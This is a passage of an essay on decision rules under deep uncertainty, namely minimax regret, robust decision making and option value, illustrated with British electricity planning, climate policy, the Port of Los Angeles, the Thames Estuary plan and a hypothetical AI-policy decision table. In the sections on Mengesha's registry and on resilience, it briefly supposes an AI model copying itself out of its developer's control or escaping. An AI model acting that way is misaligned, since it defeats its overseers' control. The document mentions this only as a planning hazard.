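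Regret also lets us weigh the error of doing too much against the error of doing too little. When doctors rely on a trial, the regret is the probability that its results will mislead them, multiplied by the harm that would follow. If a trial would lead them to the worse treatment 10 percent of the time, and that treatment helps 20 fewer patients in every 100, the regret is 2 fewer patients helped in every 100. Conventional statistical tests instead allow a 5 percent chance of one error and a 10 to 20 percent chance of the other, regardless of how much harm each would do.

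Many economists have followed Manski. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reports that expected regret is now the usual measure of error in theoretical work on how to choose policies from data. Opocher adds that the worst cases behind the results are sometimes implausible in practice, which critics consider a weakness of the approach.

Another survey of researchers would make their average estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe more precise, but it wouldn't show whether they are right. Manski's missing data pose a similar problem. He claims only that minimax regret is a reasonable way to choose in such cases, since nobody can call a choice optimal without knowing which future will come.

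### How one number or one extra option can reverse the choice

If the staged plan works less well than planners hoped, and its loss in a catastrophe is $4,500 billion instead of $3,000 billion, its largest regret rises to $2,100 billion. That is just above the halt's $1,999 billion, so a planner minimising the largest regret should now halt frontier AI. The advice changes once the staged plan's loss in a catastrophe passes $4,399 billion. The choice then depends on the number in the table that planners know least about, and not at all on the losses in a serious incident. Under the expected value rule, with probabilities of 10 percent for an incident and 1 percent for a catastrophe, the staged plan would still be far better, with an expected loss of about $60 billion against $2,006 billion for the halt.

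A defender of the rule can reply that the stakes have changed. The staged plan may now cost $2.1 trillion too much, compared with $2 trillion for the halt, and a planner who knows nothing about the odds has no reason to ignore the larger figure. That is fair, but few planners are that ignorant. Someone who thought a catastrophe even slightly less likely than no disaster would need a much larger difference before choosing the halt.

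The second problem is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the regrets of the others. A fourth option might have losses of 5,000, 5,000 and 500, as a drastic measure would if it were ruinous unless a catastrophe was coming. Its largest regret is 4,999, so nobody minimising regret would choose it. But it lowers the smallest possible loss in a catastrophe from 2,400 to 500, which raises the other options' regrets in that column.

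| Option | No disaster | Serious incident | Catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Watch only | 0 | 140 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Staged plan | 9 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Halt | 1,999 | 1,960 | 1,900 | 1,999 |
| Drastic measure | 4,999 | 4,940 | 0 | 4,999 |

The planner should now choose the halt, although neither the halt nor the staged plan has changed. This is like a diner switching from fish to chicken on hearing that the restaurant also has lobster. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a new option with suitable losses can always reverse the choice in favour of any option that does best in some future. The rule can also produce circular preferences. For example, three options might have losses of 0, 1 and 2, of 1, 2 and 0, and of 2, 0 and 1 across three futures. When a planner compares them two at a time, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the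 first beats the third.

Savage himself gave the standard argument against rules that behave like this. Minimax regret violates the axioms for rational choice that he published in 1954. Anyone who obeys those axioms must act as if they had given every future a probability and were maximising expected utility.

Defenders of minimax regret have answered with axioms of their own. In 2011 the economist Jörg Stoye listed eight that together lead to the rule. One allows a new option that isn't chosen to affect the decision only if it does better than every existing option in at least one future. On this view, the drastic measure matters because it shows how much of the damage people could have avoided, and a planner who learns that may reasonably judge the staged plan more harshly.

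Anderson and Zachary also show that combining the regrets in a different way is not enough to remove the problem. Under mild conditions, any method of ranking options by their regrets either permits such reversals or amounts to minimising the expected loss under some set of probabilities. A planner who wants to use regret without probabilities must therefore tolerate the reversals. That may be acceptable if every option is a serious one, but it is much harder to accept if someone can change a national policy by proposing a measure that nobody intends to adopt.

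For planners who worry about such manipulation, Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret from the median option in each future instead of the best one. The staged plan then wins in the original table, and it still wins when the drastic measure is added, because one extreme option changes the median much less than the minimum. Using the median makes manipulation harder, but some reversals are still possible.

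### Britain's "least worst regret"

British electricity planners have used minimax regret for years under the name "least worst regret". National Grid, which ran the high-voltage network, used it each year to decide which grid reinforcements to start. In such decisions, several firms may propose competing projects, and one of them could gain by adding a proposal that tips the result. Anderson and Zachary warn of this but do not report that any firm has done it.

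The planners have also used the rule to advise the government on how much generating capacity to buy, up to four years before the winter in question. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, reconstructs the 2015 recommendation, which concerned the winter of 2019–20. The planners drew up 19 versions of that winter: five main scenarios and 14 variants, such as a colder winter or less wind power. For each version they calculated the cost of each possible level of capacity:

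cost = £17,000 × expected shortfall in megawatt-hours + £49,000 × capacity in megawatts.

The first figure is an estimate of what customers lose when a megawatt-hour of electricity is not supplied, and the second is the yearly cost of a megawatt of new capacity. An unnecessary gigawatt therefore costs £49 million a year. To get the regrets, the planners subtracted the lowest cost in each version from the cost of each level of capacity in that version. They then found the largest regret for each level and recommended the level where it was smallest, which was 47.9 gigawatts.

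Zachary found that two of the 19 versions determined the answer. One combined slow economic and technical change with low demand, and the other combined high consumption with a cold winter. Neither was among the five main scenarios. The worst mistake is buying too much if demand is low and buying too little if the winter is cold, so the planner chooses the capacity where those two regrets are equal. The other 17 versions could have changed considerably without affecting the result, as long as none became more extreme than these two.

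Zachary proved that two scenarios always determine the answer when a planner has one quantity to set and each additional unit does less good than the one before. With more quantities to set, the number of scenarios that determine the answer is at most one more than the number of quantities, according to Anderson and Zachary. Planners who adopt the rule to avoid arguing about probabilities therefore have to argue about which extreme scenarios to include. They may also be using probabilities without knowing it. An official who minimised expected cost would have chosen the same capacity by giving the low-demand version a probability of 68 percent, the cold winter 32 percent and everything else zero, which nobody would defend as a forecast.

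In this case the choice of rule made little practical difference. Giving all 19 versions equal probability leads to 48.0 gigawatts, and giving equal probability to only the five main scenarios leads to 47.7. The difference is worth about £15 million a year. Zachary attributes this to the versions being spread fairly evenly between the extremes and having cost curves of similar shape. Scenarios for AI are unlikely to meet these conditions, since they range from no harm to human extinction.

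In 2017 National Grid responded to the criticism by publishing a detailed check, based on Zachary's analysis, of how its choice of scenarios affected the result. The check supported that year's recommendation. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts was still concerned that the two decisive scenarios might be too extreme.

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) now does this work. It still uses least worst regret but no longer relies on that rule alone. For 2027–28 it recommended buying 5.0 gigawatts in the auction held a year ahead, according to the British energy department's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report* (2026). That figure includes a "risk premium" of 0.4 gigawatts on top of the rule's result. NESO first added such a premium in 2025 to keep supplies as reliable as in earlier recommendations, because it had moved more of the uncertainty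 into random simulations and was comparing fewer separate scenarios.

The panel supported the premium but called it ad hoc and asked for clear criteria. It noted that the two cost figures in the formula are more than ten years old, and that ministers have consistently bought more security than the official standard requires. It also said that NESO's reputation would suffer in a blackout, while NESO pays nothing for unnecessary capacity, so it could be expected to favour buying too much. The panel had no evidence that NESO had substantially exploited its position. An AI safety agency would have a similar incentive when choosing which disasters to list, and an AI company might have the opposite one.

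### A hundred climate policies in a hundred models

Climate researchers have applied the rule to a problem closer to AI, with high stakes and competing models. The July 2026 study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* combines five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two estimates of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming, which gives 100 versions of the world. The researchers calculated the best emissions path for each version, then tested all 100 of these policies in every version and recorded how much worse each one did than the policy designed for that version.

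The policy with the smallest maximum regret brings net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050 and below zero soon afterwards. Peak warming under this policy averages 2.2°C and does not exceed 2.6°C in any version. Across all 10,000 combinations, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches as high as 5°C. About 80 percent of the candidate policies do not reach net zero by 2050.

Minimising regret favours fast cuts because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. Most of the highest regrets come from versions in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so, as in the British case, a minority of the scenarios has most of the influence. The original damage estimate in those versions implied that warming would eventually make cold countries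 such as Finland and Mongolia thousands of times richer, so the researchers capped the gains at five times a country's normal output.

The researchers also tried minimising the average regret, which gives extreme cases less influence. The resulting policy reduces emissions slightly more slowly but still ends them by 2050. The main difference comes after that, when several more decades pass before the policy removes more carbon dioxide than people emit. The researchers conclude that their finding does not depend much on which form of regret a planner uses.

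They contrast both results with a policy that treats all 100 versions as equally likely and maximises expected welfare. That policy ends emissions nearly 30 years later, and they attribute the difference to trying to avoid regret. This can't explain the difference for average regret, because minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare. The best possible result in each version is fixed, whatever policy is chosen. In the decision table, for example, the average regrets are 913 for watching, 203 for the staged plan and 1,320 for the halt. Each is exactly 820 below the average loss, so the ranking stays the same.

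The gap most likely comes from the list of options. The researchers chose the average-regret policy from their 100 candidates, each designed for a single version of the world, but they designed the later policy for all the versions together. If they had included it among the candidates, it should have had the lowest average regret. The minimax result may still reflect caution about extreme damage, but we cannot tell from the 30-year difference how much of the speed comes from that caution and how much from the list. The study also assumes that governments fix their policy at the start and never revise it as they learn.

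### Choosing the futures and the options

An AI planner would need a list of futures that people with different views could accept, since each side can change the answer by adding a future without saying how likely it is. Suppose a campaigner for a halt adds human extinction, valued as before at $3,400 trillion for the United States, and argues that a halt would reduce that loss by just a thousandth compared with the staged plan. The staged plan's largest regret becomes $3,400 billion, and the planner should halt. An opponent then adds a future in which a reckless rival takes the lead if the country halts, and the halt loses $7,000 billion. If the staged plan would lose no more than $3,000 billion there, the halt's regret is at least $4,000 billion, and the planner should go back to the staged plan.

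Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners at least say which futures are less likely than others, then calculate each option's expected regret under the probabilities that fit that order and make the regret largest. Suppose everyone agrees that a catastrophe is no more likely than a serious incident, and that a serious incident is no more likely than no disaster. The largest expected regret is then 913 for watching, 203 for the staged plan and 1,999 for the halt.

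This small amount of agreement also prevents both of the earlier reversals. The staged plan's figure rises to 703 if its loss in a catastrophe is 4,500, and to 836 if the drastic measure is added to the list. Both are well below the halt's 1,999. Adding the campaigner's extinction column, with extinction ranked as no more likely than a catastrophe, would raise the staged plan's figure only to about 1,000. But if the halt reduced the loss from extinction by a hundredth instead of a thousandth, that figure would be about 8,700 and the planner should halt.

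A planner should also check that each measure on the list is technically and politically possible before calculating regrets, because an impossible one can make a good plan look bad. The result can also depend on whether the planner judges measures separately or together. An example from Anderson and Zachary can be applied to two identical safeguards, each of which wastes $3 billion if no attack comes and saves $4 billion if one does. Judged separately, each is worth buying, since the largest regret is $3 billion from buying it and $4 billion from going without. If the planner judges them together, the largest regret is $6 billion from buying both, $8 billion from buying neither and $4 billion from buying one. Two agencies working separately would therefore buy both safeguards, while a single agency using the same rule and figures would buy one.

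## Which plans hold up across many futures?

All the rules so far start from a short list of futures, and whoever writes the list can change the answer. Robust decision making (RDM), a method that the American research organisation RAND developed around 2000, replaces the short list with hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. Planners use it to look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of those futures, and to learn where each plan fails.

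### Running the analysis backwards

Analysts usually predict first and act second. They settle on a forecast, or on a probability for each outcome, and then work out the best response to it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe two ways this goes wrong. People who disagree about the forecast may argue over it and never get as far as discussing plans. Or they accept the forecast and choose a plan that fails when events turn out differently. RDM reverses the order, starting with a plan and looking for the futures in which it fails:

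1. The people making the decision and those it affects agree on their goals, their options and what they don't know.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model many times, with a different combination of assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures where a plan fails from those where it succeeds.
4. The group revises the plan and tests it again, or compares the remaining plans' costs and weaknesses and chooses one.

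A water agency in southern California went through these steps in 2007. Its existing plan ran to 2030 and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure if costs were at least 20 percent above the original estimate. It failed in about 120. Most of the failures occurred when three things went wrong together: at least 10 percent less rain fell, less of that rain soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Checking supplies every five years and correcting any growing shortfall cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also recycled and stored more water, which failed in 25. More ambitious versions failed even less often but were harder to carry out. According to Lempert and colleagues, who developed the method and so are not neutral judges of it, even customers who doubted climate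 change came to support the plan.

A forecast's conclusion can depend on a single assumption, as it did in a dispute over terrorism insurance. In 2007 the US Congress debated, and then renewed, a federal guarantee for insurers. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had both estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied that payment from nothing to full compensation, along with 16 other inputs, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money over most of the range. Almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed the two agencies' conclusion.

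### Should the Port of Los Angeles raise its terminals?

In *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions*, Lempert, Sriver and Keller (2012) applied the method to four facilities at the Port of Los Angeles. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) published a revised analysis of one of them, the underside of the container terminals, under the same title.

The port has 20 of these terminals. Their edges stand about 3.7 metres above mean sea level, and high-voltage cables run underneath at 2.8 metres. The sea had not flooded them in recent decades, and the highest water in about a century of tide records was roughly 1.5 metres above average. Hardening a terminal might mean moving the cables and raising the structure, which costs far less during a major upgrade than at other times. The port therefore had to decide whether to pay extra for hardening at the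 next upgrade, which the researchers assumed would be in 2020.

If the port does not harden a terminal and floods later become too frequent, it has to rebuild early and loses the years of use that remained. As a share of the cost of an upgrade, the saving from hardening is

(L − τ)/L × e^(−0.05τ) − h,

where L is the terminal's lifetime in years, τ is the number of years before flooding forces a rebuild, and h is the cost of hardening. The 0.05 discounts future costs at 5 percent a year. Suppose hardening costs 1 percent of the upgrade and the terminal would last 75 years. If floods would force a rebuild after 50 years, hardening avoids a loss worth 2.7 percent of the upgrade today, so it pays. If they would force one after 65 years, the avoided loss is only 0.5 percent and hardening is a waste. The formula leaves out flood damage and lost trade, which would strengthen the case for hardening,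 and any cheaper repairs the port might try before rebuilding, which would weaken it.

The researchers treated ordinary sea-level rise as well understood because a simple curve fits two centuries of measurements. They treated five other inputs as deeply uncertain and gave each a range instead of a probability.

| Uncertain input | Range tested |
|---|---|
| Extra sea-level rise if polar ice starts melting abruptly | 0 to 30 mm a year |
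| Year when the abrupt melting starts | 2010 to 2100 |
| Spread of hourly water levels around the yearly average | Today's spread to 10% wider |
| Lifetime of the terminal | 30 to 100 years |
| Yearly chance of flooding that would force a rebuild | 5% to 50% |

In a sample of 500 combinations spread evenly over these ranges, hardening at a cost of 1 percent paid for itself in 173 and lost money in 327. In a few cases it saved up to 20 times what it cost.

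A search of the results found that hardening paid mainly when three conditions held together: the sea rose fast (about 2 metres by 2100), the terminal lasted more than 50 years, and the spread of hourly water levels widened by at least 3 percent, as it would if storms grew worse. Hardening paid in 109 of the 113 futures that met all three conditions, and in 64 futures that did not. The amount of flooding the port could tolerate made little difference, so nobody had to agree on it.

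The researchers then calculated that hardening was worth the money only if this combination had at least about a 7 percent chance of occurring, a break-even probability like those in the decision table. Two sets of projections put the chance of sea level rising fast enough at 14 and 16 percent. For all three conditions together to reach 7 percent, the other two would need a joint probability of at least 44 to 50 percent, which seems too high. No terminal at the port had lasted 50 years, and a 3 percent wider spread was at the top of the range that one study projected for the coast near San Francisco. Sriver and colleagues concluded that the port could reasonably decide not to harden, even at 1 percent of the cost of the upgrade.

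The port itself estimated the cost at about 25 percent. The researchers tested 1 percent because it was near the most that the port might sensibly pay for this facility, and they chose prices for the other three the same way.

| Facility | Height above mean sea level | Hardening cost tested, as share of upgrade | Break-even probability | Chance of fast enough sea-level rise | Joint probability needed for the other two conditions |
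|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top of terminals | 3.7 m | 0.1% | 11% | 14–16% | 69–79% |
| Underside of terminals | 2.8 m | 1% | 7% | 14–16% | 44–50% |
| Berths 206–209 | 2.3 m | 5% | 10% | 13–16% | 63–77% |
| Alameda and Harry Bridges Crossing | 1.9 m | 25% | 14% | 34–35% | 40–41% |

Only the Alameda and Harry Bridges Crossing, the lowest of the four, merited serious consideration at the port's estimated cost. For the other three, hardening would have to become 5 times cheaper at the berths, 25 times cheaper under the terminals and 250 times cheaper on top of them. The case for hardening the crossing was still marginal. Its lifetime had to exceed 30 years, the shortest tested, so the decision depended on whether the spread of water levels had at least a 40 percent chance of widening by 2 percent, and some studies expected no widening.

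A conventional analysis of the terminals' underside, with probabilities for everything except the terminal's lifetime, gave the same advice. The chance that hardening would pay for itself was never above 16 percent, even for a terminal lasting 100 years. RDM also showed that the decision depended heavily on melting ice and storms, which scientists understood least, and it let an official who distrusted the projections see how wrong they would have to be to change the advice. The extra computing took a few minutes on a laptop. The port now considers sea-level rise when it invests in new infrastructure, according to *Port of Los Angeles' Resiliency in Capital Improvement Projects* (2022).

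### Who sets the limits?

RDM users need to say which losses are acceptable. For the decision table, suppose a planner will accept losses below $100 billion without a catastrophe and up to $3,000 billion with one. The last column below shows the results if the planner lowers the second limit to $2,500 billion.

| Option | No disaster | Serious incident | Catastrophe, limit 3,000 | Catastrophe, limit 2,500 |
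|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch only | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Staged plan | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Halt | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The staged plan passes in every future with the higher limit, but no option does with the lower one. Choosing the limit is therefore a value judgment. A planner must be willing to lose $2 trillion even if AI turns out to be harmless for the halt to pass, or $3 trillion in a catastrophe for the staged plan to pass.

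A planner following RDM would respond to the failure by looking for a better plan. The staged plan loses $60 billion in a serious incident, so the planner could add almost $40 billion of precautions without breaking the first limit. The planner would then need to find out whether any precautions at that price would reduce the loss in a catastrophe to $2,500 billion.

### Does "good enough" depend on hidden probabilities?

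*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines the rule that RDM's developers tend to recommend, which is to choose the plan that gives satisfactory results across the widest range of possibilities. Mogensen and Thorstad see the rule's appeal, since a plan that is best according to one estimate of the probabilities may be disastrous according to others that fit the evidence equally well. But they ask whether the rule relies on the very probabilities that its users say they lack.

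A planner has to weigh futures against one another only when no plan passes in all of them. Choosing the plan that passes in the most futures treats them all as equally likely, so the result depends on how the planner divides them. With the lower limit in the table, the staged plan passes in two of the three futures and the halt in one. If the planner divides "catastrophe" into nine columns, one for each possible cause, the halt passes in nine of the eleven futures and the staged plan still passes in only two.

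A planner can instead test a plan against many sets of probabilities, but this raises a similar problem. Suppose ten forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, 2 percent and so on up to 10 percent, and the planner thinks each is equally likely to be right. The planner then has a single probability, the average of 5.5 percent, and could use expected value. Savage, who proposed minimax regret, made this objection to probabilities about probabilities.

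Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that no single one of the ten estimates is the right one. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is thin, even a perfectly rational person would have only a range of probabilities. The share of estimates under which a plan does well then describes how broad its support is, not how likely the plan is to be right, just as a proposal that wins 70 percent of a committee's votes does not necessarily have a 70 percent chance of being right.

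Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how convincing this reply is. People who work on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", as if a correct set existed and nobody had found it. The reply also fails when the planner counts futures, as RDM users commonly do, because exactly one future will happen. In that case, they think the charge of hidden probabilities is harder to rebut.

In the Los Angeles study, the researchers used the 500 futures to find the conditions that mattered, then looked for evidence on how likely those conditions were. They did not treat the 173 successes as a 35 percent chance that hardening would be worth its cost. But to get the 7 percent threshold, they separated the futures that met the conditions from those that did not, and weighted the futures within each group equally. Sriver and colleagues note that the threshold would be higher if the futures with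 the largest savings were less likely than the rest. The researchers therefore did use probabilities, but late in the analysis and mostly for a few conditions that anyone could inspect. RDM is easier to defend as a way to find out which probabilities matter than as a way to avoid using them.

### Why accept good enough instead of the best?

A planner could seek robustness by choosing the plan that performs best under the largest share of the probability estimates, rather than settling for one that is good enough. RDM's developers cite a rule of this kind, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, as an inspiration. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore ask what justifies accepting a plan that is only good enough.

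The economist Herbert Simon's classic defence of accepting a good enough option is that searching takes effort, so a house hunter may sensibly stop at the first house that meets their needs. This defence does not apply to RDM users, because they compare plans they already have. The philosopher Michael Slote went further and argued that people may reasonably take a good offer for their house even when they could get a better one with no extra effort. Few officials could defend such a choice to taxpayers. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid this consequence by making "good enough" a requirement that a plan must meet. The planner can then still reject any plan that another one dominates.

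Their own defence comes from voting theory, and they treat each set of probabilities as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names only a favourite, as in most elections. Suppose 60 percent of the voters favour a climate policy that combines a carbon tax with subsidies, and 40 percent favour the tax alone. The combined policy wins. But if it is offered in two versions, with generous and modest subsidies, its supporters may split evenly, and the tax wins with 40 percent against 30 and 30. If voters can instead approve of every policy they find acceptable, most supporters of one combined version will also approve of the other, and the split does no harm. This matters for AI policy because anyone can divide a licensing scheme or a safety fund into a dozen versions.

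The defence works only if the standard for approving a plan does not depend on which other plans are considered. RAND's researchers usually define an acceptable plan as one with low regret, which does depend on the other options. They reason that leaders want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed limit, especially where a global catastrophe is possible. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

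They do not claim to have settled the matter. Other voting methods also avoid split votes, and some need no limit, which they consider the main obstacle to their argument. There is also little evidence on whether RDM leads to better long-term decisions. The method is recent and its results will take decades to appear, so studies have mostly looked at how people use and view its tools.

### Preparing for AI without agreeing on the odds

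Lempert (2025) makes a general case for this way of working in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*. He argues that after 75 years of extraordinary growth in human activity, society will inevitably transform in some way, and that the change is sure to surprise both experts and leaders. Experts who offer predictions in these conditions may lose the public's trust and hinder good decisions. Lempert recommends that they use several models, keep learning, and work out robust solutions with the people affected. In a shorter essay, *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), he includes disruptive new technologies among the results of that growth.

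Mengesha (2026) applies the idea to AI companies in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The leading developers have published policies listing the dangerous capabilities that would make them tighten safeguards or withhold a model. Mengesha objects that each policy covers one company and treats each type of hazard separately. None specifies what should happen if, for example, a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, or a cyberattack disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. In a crisis, companies and agencies would be discussing their responses for the first time or guessing at one another's.

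Mengesha proposes a shared registry. A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of power grids and similar services, and government agencies would each file if-then plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and test them in drills. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation or better access to government contracts. They might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

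The companies and agencies would have to say what they would do in each scenario, but they would not have to agree on how likely it is. That makes the proposal attractive for AI, where forecasts conflict so much. Mengesha also cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. When they did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, partly because they could not count on each other. Publishing plans might give companies and agencies more confidence in each other, although nobody has tested this with AI companies.

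Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could also fail. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, companies might file impressive plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and everyone might feel safer than they are. Companies also have a further reason to resist, because they would bear the costs while society as a whole received the benefits. Mengesha would accept starting with a small version that has a few willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

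### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to ignore estimates of AI extinction risk, set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, but recognise that people who expect superintelligence soon will not be persuaded. They recommend resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, to both sides. Measures that build resilience include reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, increasing technical expertise in government, and using AI tools to find software flaws before attackers do.

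They contrast this with restricting who can build or obtain powerful models. They argue that as such models become cheaper to build, governments would need ever harsher controls to keep them from people who would misuse them. They add that restriction would leave the world dependent on a few companies, so one flaw or security breach could affect everyone. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also wants resilience at the core of national AI strategy, as a source of strength in competition between countries.

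This is a good argument when a disaster leaves most of society intact. A hospital that can run without its network is better off whether an AI system, a criminal gang or a faulty update brings the network down. But nobody can recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Mengesha, who also wants more resilience, concedes that prevention still comes first in expected value calculations for existential risk.

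Defenders of resilience can reply that a disaster may pass through a stage when people can still stop it. A pandemic starts in one place, and an AI system that escapes its developers still needs computers to run on. The two sides disagree about whether there would be time to act at that stage. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer depends partly on AI spreading slowly, but AI's capabilities, at least, have advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

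A fixed limit on losses doesn't settle this disagreement. If the planner adds a column for extinction, valued as before at $3,400 trillion for the United States, a plan would have to remove more than 99.9 percent of that loss to stay within a $3 trillion limit. A resilience programme would almost certainly fail to do this, and so would most forms of halt. As with the worst-case rule, the planner would then need probabilities to choose between them. Resilience can still be worth buying for the futures in the other columns, unless it uses up money or political support that prevention needs.

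### Has anyone tried this on AI policy?

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM analysis of AI policy. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and recommends it for testing how people might adapt to a rule before a government adopts it. The closest attempts use only parts of the method. The pilot study by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues covered a range of crises but relied on a few people's ratings instead of simulations. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, describe a workshop in which participants imagined a future and worked backwards to the steps that might lead to it. Girven describes crisis exercises in which officials and others test their assumptions and look for measures that hold up under uncertainty. These exercises can reveal bad assumptions, but people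 can play through only a handful of futures rather than thousands.

The decision table can show what a full analysis might produce. The staged plan costs $10 billion in advance and reduces a $5,000 billion catastrophe to $3,000 billion, so it prevents about 40 percent of the harm. Neither the size of the catastrophe nor that percentage is known. If S is the size in billions of dollars and e is the share of harm prevented, the plan stays within the $3,000 billion limit when

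10 + S × (1 − e) ≤ 3,000.

The plan passes for a catastrophe that would cause less than about $3 trillion in harm, even if its measures prevent none of it. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the measures must prevent about 70 percent of the harm. Officials could then stop arguing about the smaller disasters and concentrate on whether backups, drills and emergency powers could prevent that much harm in the largest ones.

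A real analysis would need a model that connects particular measures to the harm they prevent. The port's researchers could calculate when a given sea level would flood a terminal, but there is no accepted model of how far a given safety rule would reduce the harm from an AI system. RAND's work on terrorism insurance offers a possible starting point, because it also dealt with human attackers and unpredictable politicians. Analysts could vary the frequency of AI-assisted attacks on a power grid, the damage they do and the speed of repairs, and see which defences still work. For loss of control, they would have to run several rival models and look for measures that perform acceptably in all of them.

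## When can planners wait for warning signs?

The southern Californian water agency made its plan much more robust by adding regular checks on supplies, without needing a better forecast. It only had to notice trouble early and have time to respond. A planner who can count on both can reasonably delay the most expensive precautions, but it is doubtful that an AI planner can count on either.

### What an open choice is worth

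Suppose a planner is deciding whether to develop a piece of wilderness and doesn't yet know how valuable it is in its natural state. Development is permanent, but undeveloped land can still be developed later. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that if the planner will know more by then, waiting has an additional value. This is called option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

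In the forest example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, preserving the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic material and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting and then clearing it for farming is worth 140 either way. If the chances are even and clearing it today is worth 200, a planner who had to decide today would clear it, because preserving it for good is worth only 190 on average. A planner who waits can preserve the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if not, which is worth 230 on average. The option value is the difference of 30. This planner has no special dislike of risk, so the case for waiting comes entirely from the chance to learn.

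The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. The value of waiting also depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Some information about AI arrives that way, for example when researchers find better ways to test existing systems. Other information arrives only when companies build more capable systems or millions of people start using them, so a planner who halts development or deployment gives up that information.

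Option value doesn't always favour precaution, because precautions can also be irreversible. On climate change, the OECD describes two kinds of irreversibility: governments can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions, and they can't go back and prevent warming that happens while they wait. In AI, a company that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download can't take it back, but a halt could also do permanent harm by delaying cures or giving a rival a permanent lead. Option value favours whichever step is easier to undo, and people who disagree about AI often disagree about which step that is.

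Option value can be large or small. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, 158 people valued waiting a year to learn more at over three quarters of what they would pay for the improvement. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered less than getting the ordinary values right, such as the benefits to other countries.

In the decision table, with a 10 percent chance of a serious incident and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the staged plan has the lowest expected loss, at $44.9 billion. If planners could find out which future was coming before they chose, their expected loss would be $30.9 billion. Even perfect information is therefore worth only $14 billion, and planners should not accept a delay that costs more than that.

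### A hundred-year plan for the Thames

London's flood planners have applied these ideas. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates more than 500 metres long, protects the city from storm surges, which can raise the water in the estuary by 1 to 3 metres. Britain built it in response to the 1953 storm that also flooded the Netherlands. It opened in 1984, and its designers expected it to last until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began work on Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for the rest of the century. The work took six years and cost about £16 million, and the agency issued the final plan in 2012.

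The planners did not know how far the sea would rise, and climate models of the time probably underestimated it because they left out important processes, especially the way ice sheets break up. The planners used 90 centimetres by 2100 as their central estimate, but they also wanted an extreme scenario that was still physically plausible. The first version added the largest believable contributions from every known source, for a total of 4.2 metres. Scientists reduced it to 2.7 metres after new modelling and a closer look at evidence from the distant past.

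The planners used the extreme scenario, a rise of 4.2 metres, to check that London would still have a workable defence if the worst happened, and to avoid ruling out that defence in the meantime. Nobody proposed building walls for that rise straight away. The worst-case rule would have required the planners to choose the option that did best at 4.2 metres, which was a new barrage across the estuary. Because they used the scenario only as a test, the reduction to 2.7 metres did not change what they planned to build first.

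They drew up several adaptation pathways. Each pathway is a sequence of measures, and the later measures are taken only when the water reaches a certain level. The first pathway uses the existing barrier as much as possible.

| Rise in water level | Next step on the first pathway |
|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise the smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Rotate the barrier's gates further than normal and restore high walls upstream |
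| 80–90 cm | Improve the barrier itself and raise the defences downstream |
| About 2.3 m | The pathway reaches its limit |

Other pathways use land to store floodwater, replace the barrier with a new one, or end with the barrage. They all start with the same measures and diverge only after the water has risen by more than 50 centimetres. Even then, London can move from one to another at low cost. The planners could therefore start work without agreeing on how high the sea would be in 2100.

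Each measure has a trigger, which has to come well before the measure is needed because large structures take decades to plan and build. In simplified form,

trigger level = level at which the measure is needed − yearly rise × years needed to plan and build it.

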